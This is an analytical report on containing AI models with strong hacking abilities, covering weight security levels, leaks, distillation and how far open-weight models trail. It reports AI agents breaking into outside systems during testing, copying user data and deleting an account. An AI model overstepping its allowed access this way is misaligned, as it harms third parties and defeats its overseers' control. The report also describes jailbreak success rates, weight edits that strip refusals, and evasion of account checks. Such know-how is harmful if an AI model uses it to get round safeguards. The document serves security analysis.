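
The size of the weights helps the defender, as size may have helped protect the CIA's Gold folder. If a company limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes almost twelve days to copy, which gives the company time to notice. But RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be very useful and hardly affect customers, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. A popular model sends out a lot of data every day, and a limit high enough to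 allow that also lets a thief copy the weights faster.

The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their views on the top two levels ranged from the belief that SL3 would stop any attacker to the belief that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 because some of the measures still had to be developed.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

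On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. A company at SL3 should be able to stop most criminals, but not a capable state that badly wants its weights. The newspaper cited security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not confirm the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

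Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has examined the companies' security, thinks they are "not even fully" at SL3. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* also quotes Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA and was later a deputy national security adviser, as saying the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together on the problem. Gupta gives no reply from OpenAI.

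Neither Gupta nor Reuters says who carried out the assessments. RAND also did not design its levels as a formal standard, so two careful reviewers could rate the same company differently. But the finding is credible for Anthropic, because the company had already said much the same about itself.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said it designed its protections to withstand criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to rud.is. The protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several zero-days in one attack. Anthropic said no leading AI developer could yet withstand those attackers. The protections follow Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard, which it described in a May 2025 report and which is separate from RAND's SL3. SL3 covers insiders more broadly, which may be one reason Rosen thinks Anthropic falls short of it.

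The August report lists ten controls at Anthropic, including approval by two people for access to the weights, hardware security keys for staff, and limits on which programs can run and how fast data can leave. RAND puts hardware keys in SL2, approval by more than one person in SL3 and strict limits on programs in SL4. Anthropic therefore meets parts of several levels, but that does not place it at the highest of them. Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work.

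States are harder to stop partly because they can reuse attack tools they already have. RAND warns against judging security by what it would cost to develop an attack from scratch. In RAND's example, developing a way to break into a popular browser might cost $500,000, but an agency that already has one pays very little to use it on another target.

Even the assumption that SL3 stops criminals may be out of date. One reason RAND gave for SL4's four layers of security was attackers' access to large numbers of zero-days, which it associated with states in 2024. Mythos Preview has since found many zero-days, and Cathedral's AI agents quickly got into Anthropic's business systems, though they did not reach the weights. A criminal group with a strong enough model might now be able to do some of what RAND expected only states to do.

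Anthropic expects attackers to improve faster than defences, according to rud.is, even though defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. It gives two other reasons why protecting weights will get harder: it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as it makes other ways of misusing or copying its models harder. Stricter customer checks may therefore push determined attackers towards stealing the weights, which Anthropic could not undo.

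METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers commit to protecting the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. OpenAI has put GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk. Two days before the Financial Times report, the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. If a model contributed to those discoveries, a state that stole it might be able to repeat them.

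### Leaked models and stolen know-how

Weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and copies soon spread beyond them. In early 2024 an employee of a customer leaked a model made by the French company Mistral. RAND counts these as at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

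Both leaks came through people who had received the weights legitimately, without a break-in at the developer, so Meta and Mistral had the same problem as Fortra did with Cobalt Strike. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this risk by not giving customers the weights of their restricted models. The leaks are poor evidence of how much harm a stolen hacking model would do, because models from 2023 and early 2024 were far weaker than current ones at finding and exploiting flaws.

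In 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. The files did not contain model weights. Ding had undisclosed ties to technology companies in China at the time. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Technical documents are usually easier to take than weights because they are smaller and more employees need them. An engineer can even memorise a model's architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such know-how. RAND considers it harder to protect than weights because some of it can leak in a short conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. But a rival who gets the know-how still needs the data and computing power to train a model, whereas stolen weights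 are already trained.

### Thefts that stay secret

Public reports are a poor guide to how often anyone steals weights. Criminals, though, would probably reveal a theft by demanding a ransom, advertising the model or publishing it. A long period without any of these signs would be fair evidence that criminals did not have a leading model.

The same lack of public cases would be much weaker evidence about states, because an intelligence agency has as much reason to hide a stolen model as a copied exploit. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. Intrusions by advanced groups also tend to go undiscovered for years. Counting only known cases would therefore underestimate the danger.

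A developer's assurance about its weights is more credible when it concerns a particular incident. Anthropic says that neither the contractors in April nor Cathedral in October reached its weights, and in both cases it knew which systems to check. The company would find it much harder to show that nobody had ever copied its weights, because it would have to rule out intruders it had never noticed.

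For months, Anthropic missed break-ins that its own models carried out during tests. It found them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, quotes Gregory Allen, a former US Defense Department official, as saying, "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them." A company could miss the theft of its weights in the same way, but someone copying terabytes should be easier to spot than a few bad runs among more than 141,000, provided the company watches every place where it keeps the weights.

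A thief might also reveal the theft by using the model. If investigators thought that an attacker had used Mythos to write an exploit, Anthropic could look for a matching request in its records. If it found none, the attacker might have used a stolen copy. But another model could equally have written the exploit, or Anthropic could have deleted the records after 30 days.

### The cost of stronger protection

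Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* argues that developers should protect leading models far better than companies protect other commercial technology. Rosen says developers would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. These steps could slow the development of new models, since researchers would have to wait for approvals and have fewer ways to experiment with the weights. At SL5, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

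RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to model weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless a company cut that number drastically, perhaps to a few dozen or fewer. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks.

The SL3 measure of letting staff use weights only through restricted software is a good compromise, because most work with a model does not require reading the whole file. A researcher can send the model a task and get the result without being able to copy the weights. This helps protect the weights from both dishonest employees and hackers who have taken over an honest employee's account. The restriction is somewhat inconvenient, but much less so than keeping most researchers away from the model.

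The experts also agreed overwhelmingly on confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it. RAND thought companies could use it for weights in the near term, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Confidential computing is not among the ten controls that rud.is lists from Anthropic's report.

Full isolation is harder when a developer sells access to a model, because the servers have to receive customers' requests and return answers. RAND's SL5 therefore makes an exception for weights in commercial use and calls for new hardware to protect them. A developer could isolate a model it is still training, but the copies that serve customers would remain more exposed. A restricted model would have far fewer customers, so the developer could run it on a few especially well-protected machines. Anthropic gives up most of that advantage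 by using the same weights for Mythos and Fable.

A developer that adopts these measures alone slows its own research while its competitors carry on as before. Much of the harm from a stolen hacking model would fall on others, such as hospitals that criminals attack with it. These are good reasons for governments to require stronger protection from every leading developer, as Neuberger suggests. Rosen thinks the companies also need more help from the US government, including classified threat assessments and security expertise.

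Some of the SL5 measures could take years to put in place. If other developers match Mythos as soon as Anthropic expects, a new isolated data centre would probably come too late to preserve Anthropic's lead. Closing the remaining gaps at SL3 is more urgent, because companies can do that sooner and it would make theft by criminals and insiders harder. RAND recommends getting the lower levels right first, but says a company that needs to reach a higher level within a few years may have to start the slowest work at the same time. A developer would have to accept some disruption to its research now to protect the models it expects to build in a few years.

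## Distillation and open-weight models

Even if a developer protects its weights well, others can reach the same ability. A competitor can train its own model on the answers the developer's hosted model gives to customers, or develop the ability through its own research. If the competitor then publishes its weights, anyone can download them, including people who would fail the first developer's vetting.

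### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing faulty programs. It could distil that skill from a stronger model as follows:

1. It collects 10,000 faulty programs, each with a test that only a correct repair will pass.
2. It sends every program to the stronger model and saves the answers, including any reasoning the model shows.
3. It runs the tests and discards the answers that fail, which might leave 8,000.
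4. It trains its own model to produce the saved answer when given the faulty program. Wherever the model would have written something else, the training adjusts its weights slightly towards the saved text.
5. It checks the result on programs that its model has not seen.

Each request looks like something an ordinary customer might send.

Distillation works best when a written answer shows how to do the task, such as solving a maths problem step by step or writing in a certain style. It works less well for long tasks in which a model has to recover from its own mistakes. A saved answer may show how the stronger model dealt with its mistakes, but the weaker model will make different ones. For these tasks, the company has to train the weaker model itself, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This method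 suits exploit writing because a program can check whether an exploit worked.

A copier also can't save answers that the stronger model refuses to give. This includes the exploits that Anthropic's classifiers block for the public.

### The accusations against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, starting in late 2024 at the latest and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

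| Company | When | Models it copied from | What it wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | Reasoning, writing, legal work and agents, for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | The same four families, including Claude Fable 5 | Programming and maths, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Programming, customer service and image creation |
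| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and programming, for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT models | Programming and agents, for its Step 4 model |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

The agencies list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also don't explain, when describing what each company did, how they know which answers went into which model.

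American developers do not offer their models in China, so the companies went through intermediaries. They used proxies known as "transfer stations", which forward requests and hide their origin, much as resellers of stolen keys do. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. When a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

Lawfare describes intermediaries who pass identity checks with false documents or, if that fails, recruit real people in low-income countries to complete the checks in person. These recruits could also supply the photo ID and selfie that individuals submit to Anthropic's cyber programme. Students, professors and hobbyists use the same intermediaries, so a request sent through one does not prove that anyone is distilling.

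By February, Anthropic had counted more than 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' accusations the next day, saying they had no factual or legal basis and calling distillation a neutral and widely used technique. The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, so this part of the reply does not address their complaint about false accounts and hidden origins. CyberScoop notes that American developers face copyright lawsuits of their own. Researchers at the software company Graphistry had also suggested that Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and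 Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond when Axios asked about this in June, according to *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

The agencies want developers to look for accounts that run day and night and for new subscriptions that reach their usage limits immediately. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists what developers can then do, such as limiting the reasoning shown in answers or moving a suspect to a weaker model without saying so. An honest customer, such as a security team that scans a large network around the clock, might set off the same alarms, and secretly worse answers could make it miss a flaw. The copiers test the quality of the answers they receive, so they may notice the drop in quality sooner than the security team would.

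A model's reasoning is particularly useful for distillation because it shows how the model reached its answer. In October, researchers at the security company Xint reported a flaw in how OpenAI's service condenses long conversations. The flaw let them move traces of reasoning from one model to another, which could have made it cheaper to distil a rival system, according to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026). Xint demonstrated a possible method, but its work is not evidence that any company had used it.

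### How far open-weight models trail

The best public estimate of the lag comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks and compared their release dates with those of closed models (those available only through their developer) that had done equally well. The open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months.

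The first set of tests had 70 short tasks, ranging from ones for security novices to ones for experts. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test used simulated company networks. In one of them, called "The Last Ones", a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out. The headline range therefore makes DeepSeek's model look better at long attacks than it is.

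The gap seems to be shrinking, because AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But AISI used only a few simulated networks, which had no defenders or security software. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The result can't be used to predict how soon such models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps in April.

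A lag measured in months can also hide a wide difference in ability. NIST, the US standards agency, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of testing. Only selected partners had access during those two weeks.

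Anthropic then ran its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". The table compares their results with those of Z.ai and the testing company Irregular.

| Test | Run by | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding a flaw and confirming it | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
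| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits only | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of a program | Anthropic | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos: 6%; Kimi K3: 0% |
| Attacks in several stages | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different test |

Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported Z.ai's figures and said that nobody had independently verified them. Anthropic's figures are in Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, and in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Irregular's figures are in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

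The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's two tests are small enough to be due to chance. So on these tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to need another 6 to 12 months to catch up, but Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months later.

But the leading restricted models had also improved by then. Mythos 5 was well ahead at turning flaws into attacks, and NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American systems. Equal scores on CyberGym are a weaker guide to how models compare, because finding a flaw is easier than turning it into an attack. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also warns that when models score near the maximum on a test, the results may not show a large difference in their ability to write exploits.

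Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser component and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two already public flaws. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers and governments come to distrust open ones. But it had little commercial reason to invent a comparison that puts a much cheaper rival close to one of its best-known products. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

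Two other findings make such scores less certain. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to use code it remembered from training, but the model repeatedly used it anyway. In a separate test of finding planted flaws, remembered code contributed to about 80 per cent of the model's successes, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Such a model could do worse on software it has never seen. Scores can also be too low, because results depend heavily on the software around a model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models in a hacking test by the consultancy Booz Allen, but rivalled Mythos once the testers connected it to a program that gave it hacking tools and kept it on task. Attackers could improve an open-weight model in the same way without waiting for a new one.

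### How much came from copying

The main evidence for distillation is the timing. If the agencies are right, Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, shortly before it announced GLM-5.3.

According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai attributes every improvement in GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. Z.ai trained the model on practice hacking tasks, and KrASIA reports that its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent as a result. Practice tasks are the copier's own work, and a 30-point rise in about two months suggests that they helped a lot. But "further training" can also include training on another model's answers, so Z.ai's account does not rule out distillation.

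Kimi K3 is a rough test of whether a model's general answers are enough to pass on its hacking ability. The agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5. Fable's classifiers block requests for exploits, so Moonshot probably got mostly ordinary programming and reasoning from it. If that were enough, K3 should be good at writing exploits, but it never took full control of a program in Anthropic's test, whereas GLM-5.3 did so in four per cent of tasks.

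This fits the view that distillation passes on general skill and that the copier has to train hacking skills on its own. The evidence is weak, though, because a difference of four tasks in a hundred could be luck and the two companies' models differ in many other ways. General skill also helps with hacking. K3 got further than GLM-5.2 on NIST's simulated network, and Z.ai says GLM-5.3's cyber abilities emerged from its work on programming. A classifier that blocks exploits but allows other programming questions therefore protects only part of what makes a model good at hacking.

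Separating the two causes properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and testing both versions. No such experiment is publicly known. Distillation probably shortened the lag by supplying cheap training data, while GLM-5.3's skill with exploits probably comes more from Z.ai's own training. The evidence does not support assigning a percentage to either.

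If so, blocking distillation would slow competitors without stopping them. They would still need computing power for their own training, and DeepSeek appears to be short of it. Lawfare therefore argues that limits on exporting advanced chips to China should accompany measures against distillation. DeepSeek estimates that its V4 model trails the leading models by only about three to six months despite the existing limits.

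### Is restriction pointless if others catch up?

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the current policy favors attackers. They can download a model nearly as good as the leading ones and run it without monitoring, while Anthropic keeps most defenders from using Mythos. On this view, restricting Mythos delays attackers by a few months at most and leaves defenders worse off.

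A head start of a few months helps defenders if they use it. Fasano and colleagues say Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had similar models. Users still have to install the fixes, though, and when WannaCry struck, many had not installed a fix that had been available for 59 days. The $20.40 exploit also combined published flaws, so anyone who had installed the fixes for them would have been safe from it.

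Organisations without access to Mythos can also use the time. They can install updates faster, replace equipment that no longer receives them, and limit how far an intruder can move through their networks. Open-weight models have completed long attacks only occasionally, and in simulations without defenders. Staff who watch for intruders should therefore make such attacks harder, though the tests cannot show by how much.

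Defenders also keep a head start after an open-weight model matches an old restricted one. Those with Mythos 5 can look for flaws that GLM-5.3 would probably miss and fix them before the next open-weight model arrives. This works only while the restricted models stay ahead, and it directly helps only the organisations that have access.

Saxe's complaint is strongest for everyone else. When OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first investigated with hosted models, which refused its legitimate requests. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, according to the security company F5. In *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, Metz describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. For both companies, an open-weight model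 was more useful than a better model they could not use freely.

The same freedom means that training a published model to refuse cannot keep it safe. GLM-5.3 often refuses openly harmful requests, but in Anthropic's simulated tests simple techniques got around its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The least effective technique, a misleading cover story, worked 64 per cent of the time. After the researchers altered the weights to weaken the refusals, the model refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests and could still do most normal tasks.

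Better refusal training would make casual misuse harder, but someone with the weights can undo it, as CAISI notes about GLM-5.2. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI, finds that developers who publish such models have no commonly adopted safety standards.

The full GLM-5.3 takes a lot of computing power to run, but criminals can use the smaller version, and Saxe expects a black market in hosted open-weight models. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions are evidence of interest, but they don't establish how many attacks followed.

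Z.ai had full control over GLM-5.3 only until it published the weights. A longer delay would have given its partners and software makers more time to find and fix flaws, but it would also have kept the model from defenders such as Hugging Face and Tenzai for longer.

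## How often containment held, and for how long

Z.ai chose to give up control of GLM-5.3. Most other owners lost control involuntarily, and some did not learn of it for years. In the table, "yes" under revocation means only that the owner could stop further use.

| What escaped | Route | From first loss to discovery | Could the owner revoke it? | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA exploits published by the Shadow Brokers | Unproven | Reportedly almost at once for the first batch; unknown for the Windows tools | No | WannaCry and NotPetya |
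| NSA exploits copied by Buckeye and APT31 | Captured in use, or taken from the NSA | Years before the public knew | No | Espionage in several countries |
| CIA tools (Vault 7) | Insider | Ten and a half months | No | Cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Trenchant's exploit components | Insider | Unknown; the thefts went on for over three years | No | Cost the company $35 million; at least one unauthorised user |
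| Coruna iPhone exploits | Unknown | Unknown | No | Espionage in Ukraine; theft of cryptocurrency |
| Cobalt Strike | Cracked and leaked copies | Unknown | No | Ransomware attacks, including on hospitals |
| Hacking Team's spyware and exploits | Break-in at the vendor | Unknown | No | Criminal attacks within about two days of publication |
| LLaMA and Mistral weights | People who had them legitimately | Unknown | No | Not established |
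| Claude Mythos Preview | Contractor at a third party | About two weeks | Yes | None reported |
| Ordinary hosted models | Stolen keys, exposed servers | Rarely published | Yes, one key at a time | Bills of up to $1 million; illegal images |
| Unfinished models at Fireworks AI | Internal credentials or a cloud provider | Same day for the second breach; unknown for the first | No | Customers' data stolen in the same breaches |
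| Claude models in outside tests | Misconfigured test environments | About three to seven months | Yes, by stopping the run | User data copied; one account deleted |

Owners could revoke access only when the model ran on servers that they or their partners controlled, and only once they knew about the problem.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of leaks and the number of tools or holders that could have leaked. Nobody outside the agencies and companies knows the second number. Ten leaks would be a failure rate of 20 per cent if there were 50 restricted tools, but 1 per cent if there were 1,000.

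The number of leaks is uncertain too. A leak usually becomes news because someone publishes the tool, attacks people with it or talks to a journalist. Public reports therefore leave out tools that stayed with their holders, which makes containment look worse than it is, and thefts that nobody detected, which makes it look better. The reports cannot show which error is larger.

Discovery times have a similar bias because they exist only for losses that were discovered. The typical loss probably goes unnoticed for longer than the times in the table.

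Many incidents may not be public. In a lawsuit, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's agents caused at least 80 cyber incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in, far more than the few cases described in the press (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). The allegation has not been proven, and many of the 80 may have been minor.

No published study appears to count leaks of offensive tools against a known total. The closest is an experiment by the security company Dragos, summarised in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Between July and November, Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials, which alert their owner when someone uses them. Outsiders opened some of the addresses and used some of the credentials. Dragos found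 evidence of break-ins at AI providers and of companies in the supply chain reading prompts without permission.

Dragos knew how many secrets it had sent, so it could in principle calculate a leak rate, but the newsletter does not give one. The rate would apply to customers' prompts, which matter here mainly because a security team's prompts may describe unfixed flaws. The owner of a restricted model could test its own holders and suppliers the same way, by leaving decoy credentials in their systems and waiting to see who tries them.

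Some restricted models have no reported leak. OpenAI has offered GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions to selected users since September. Thieves have used a stolen key to access the ordinary version of Astra, but there is no known report of outsiders using the restricted functions. There is also no known report of outsiders using GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November. A few vetted customers got it first, and OpenAI planned to give every approved Daybreak Red customer access over the following weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

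No leak of Astra's restricted functions has been reported, but they have been in use for only about three months. The CIA took more than ten months to learn that it had lost its tools.

### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose each of n holders has the same chance, p, of leaking a capability in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a particular holder doesn't leak it that year is 1 − p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

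Nobody has measured p. The table uses 2 per cent as an illustration.

| Number of holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 50, about the number in Project Glasswing at launch | 64% |
| 120, the size Anthropic proposed in the spring | 91% |
| 200, about the number after the June expansion | 98% |

The more holders there are, the more likely it is that at least one will leak, even if the chance at each is small. To keep the yearly risk of a leak at 64 per cent while going from 50 holders to 200, Anthropic would have to cut each holder's yearly chance of leaking from 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Stricter security requirements for new members might achieve that, but no public data would show whether they had.

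A few months without a leak prove little. If 50 holders each have a 2 per cent chance of a leak per year, the formula gives a 78 per cent chance of no leak in any given three-month period.

The assumption of independence fails when holders share a supplier. Suppose 50 holders each have a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a year, and all of that risk comes from one shared supplier. Either the supplier has a breach and all 50 leak, or none do. The chance of at least one leak is then 2 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for independent holders. But the average number of leaking holders per year is one in both cases, because leaks through the shared supplier are rarer but involve all 50 holders at once.

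Real holders are somewhere between these extremes. They have their own careless employees, but they also share cloud companies and software. A shared supplier therefore usually adds a risk to the holders' own, and removing some holders does not reduce that added risk. One testing firm, Irregular, was involved in incidents with models from three developers.

The formula also leaves out the owner's own suppliers, such as the firm through which outsiders reached Mythos Preview.

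### The useful period of containment

The useful period of containment runs from a capability's first restricted release until outsiders first get it, whether by stealing the model, borrowing someone's access or building an equally good model themselves. Even perfect security at the developer therefore cannot extend the period beyond the day a rival publishes a comparable model.

Defenders kept most of their head start with Mythos Preview, even though the Discord group got in on launch day. The group was small, apparently had no wish to attack anyone and lost its access when Anthropic acted. A strict reading of this definition would put the useful period at zero because of that first-day access, which describes the case poorly.

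A state that secretly copied the model's weights could search for new flaws for years, and the developer could not stop it. In a count of leaks, this theft would look the same as any other leak, even though it could end containment permanently.

The length of access is also a poor measure by itself. A hostile user could collect several exploits in one afternoon and keep them, while a curious one might spend months making websites. A sensible comparison must consider who the outsiders are, what they can do with the model and whether the owner can stop them. For defenders, the most important date is when people who want to attack them can use the capability freely.

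For Mythos Preview, that date came no later than the end of August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which did about as well on some exploit-writing tests. Containment was therefore useful for less than five months. That period could have been even shorter, since a state may have secretly obtained the model.

Most forecasters had expected containment to last longer. In May, Data Protection Report's *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026) estimated that equivalent abilities would spread in 6 to 24 months. Bruce Schneier's forecast was closer. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, written after the June export controls, quotes him as expecting other models to match Mythos "within months", and open-source ones to do so slightly later.

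Each stronger model starts a new period, so GLM-5.3 ended the useful period for Mythos Preview's abilities but not for those of Mythos 5.

### What each measure changes

If each holder has the illustrative 2 per cent chance of leaking, cutting the number of holders from 50 to 12 lowers the chance of a leak from 64 to 22 per cent. An owner can also limit how many people have access within each organisation. Anthropic counts every administrator towards its caps of 75 and 25 users, and suspends the programme's access across a customer's developer console if the customer exceeds its cap. Neither measure slows a rival that is training its own model.

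Faster detection shortens a leak. If Anthropic had noticed the Discord group after one day instead of two weeks, it could have cut the group's time with the model by more than 90 per cent. Detection helps much less against someone who needs only one exploit or has copied a file.

Revocable access makes detection worth more, because the owner can act on what it finds.

Faster patching reduces the harm from a capability that has already escaped. It works whether the attacker stole a model, rented access to one or downloaded it legally, so it is the only one of these measures that still helps after the useful period has ended.

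It is also hard to speed up. Vicens reports in *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated* that, according to a researcher with early access to Mythos, AI had already been finding more flaws than people could handle. The researcher said the hard part was checking the flaws, deciding which mattered most and fixing them without breaking anything. On this view, Mythos gave attackers less new capability than policymakers feared, while adding to the backlog of flaws that defenders already had.

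Attackers are getting faster at using patches to find the flaws they fix. A November 2026 ETV Bharat article describes a Google report on an automated system that compared software before and after an update, worked out what the update had fixed and attacked sites that had not installed it. In at least one case this took hours and needed no human involvement. Future victims may have less than a day to install a patch, compared with the 59 days WannaCry's victims had to install Microsoft's.

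According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative for security professionals who protect critical infrastructure. Such programmes can produce fixes sooner, but organisations such as hospitals still have to install them.

### Wider or narrower access

The argument over how many defenders should have these models became public in the spring, when the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to Glasswing. It objected over security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, among the officials who thought Anthropic had less computing power than its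 competitors. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports. In June it added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number in the earlier plan.

Only the security objection concerns containment, and the many-holders formula supports it. David Lindner of Contrast Security reasoned the same way when he called a leak "bound to happen". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the limited release in *Claude Mythos #2*. He thought the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous to release widely until the most important software was much more secure, and that all the alternatives were "vastly worse".

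Supporters of wider access argue that attackers will not wait for excluded defenders to catch up. This argument drew the most support after 12 June, when Anthropic announced that the US government had suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*. Officials were reportedly worried about Chinese access to Mythos and had also heard from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it within days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

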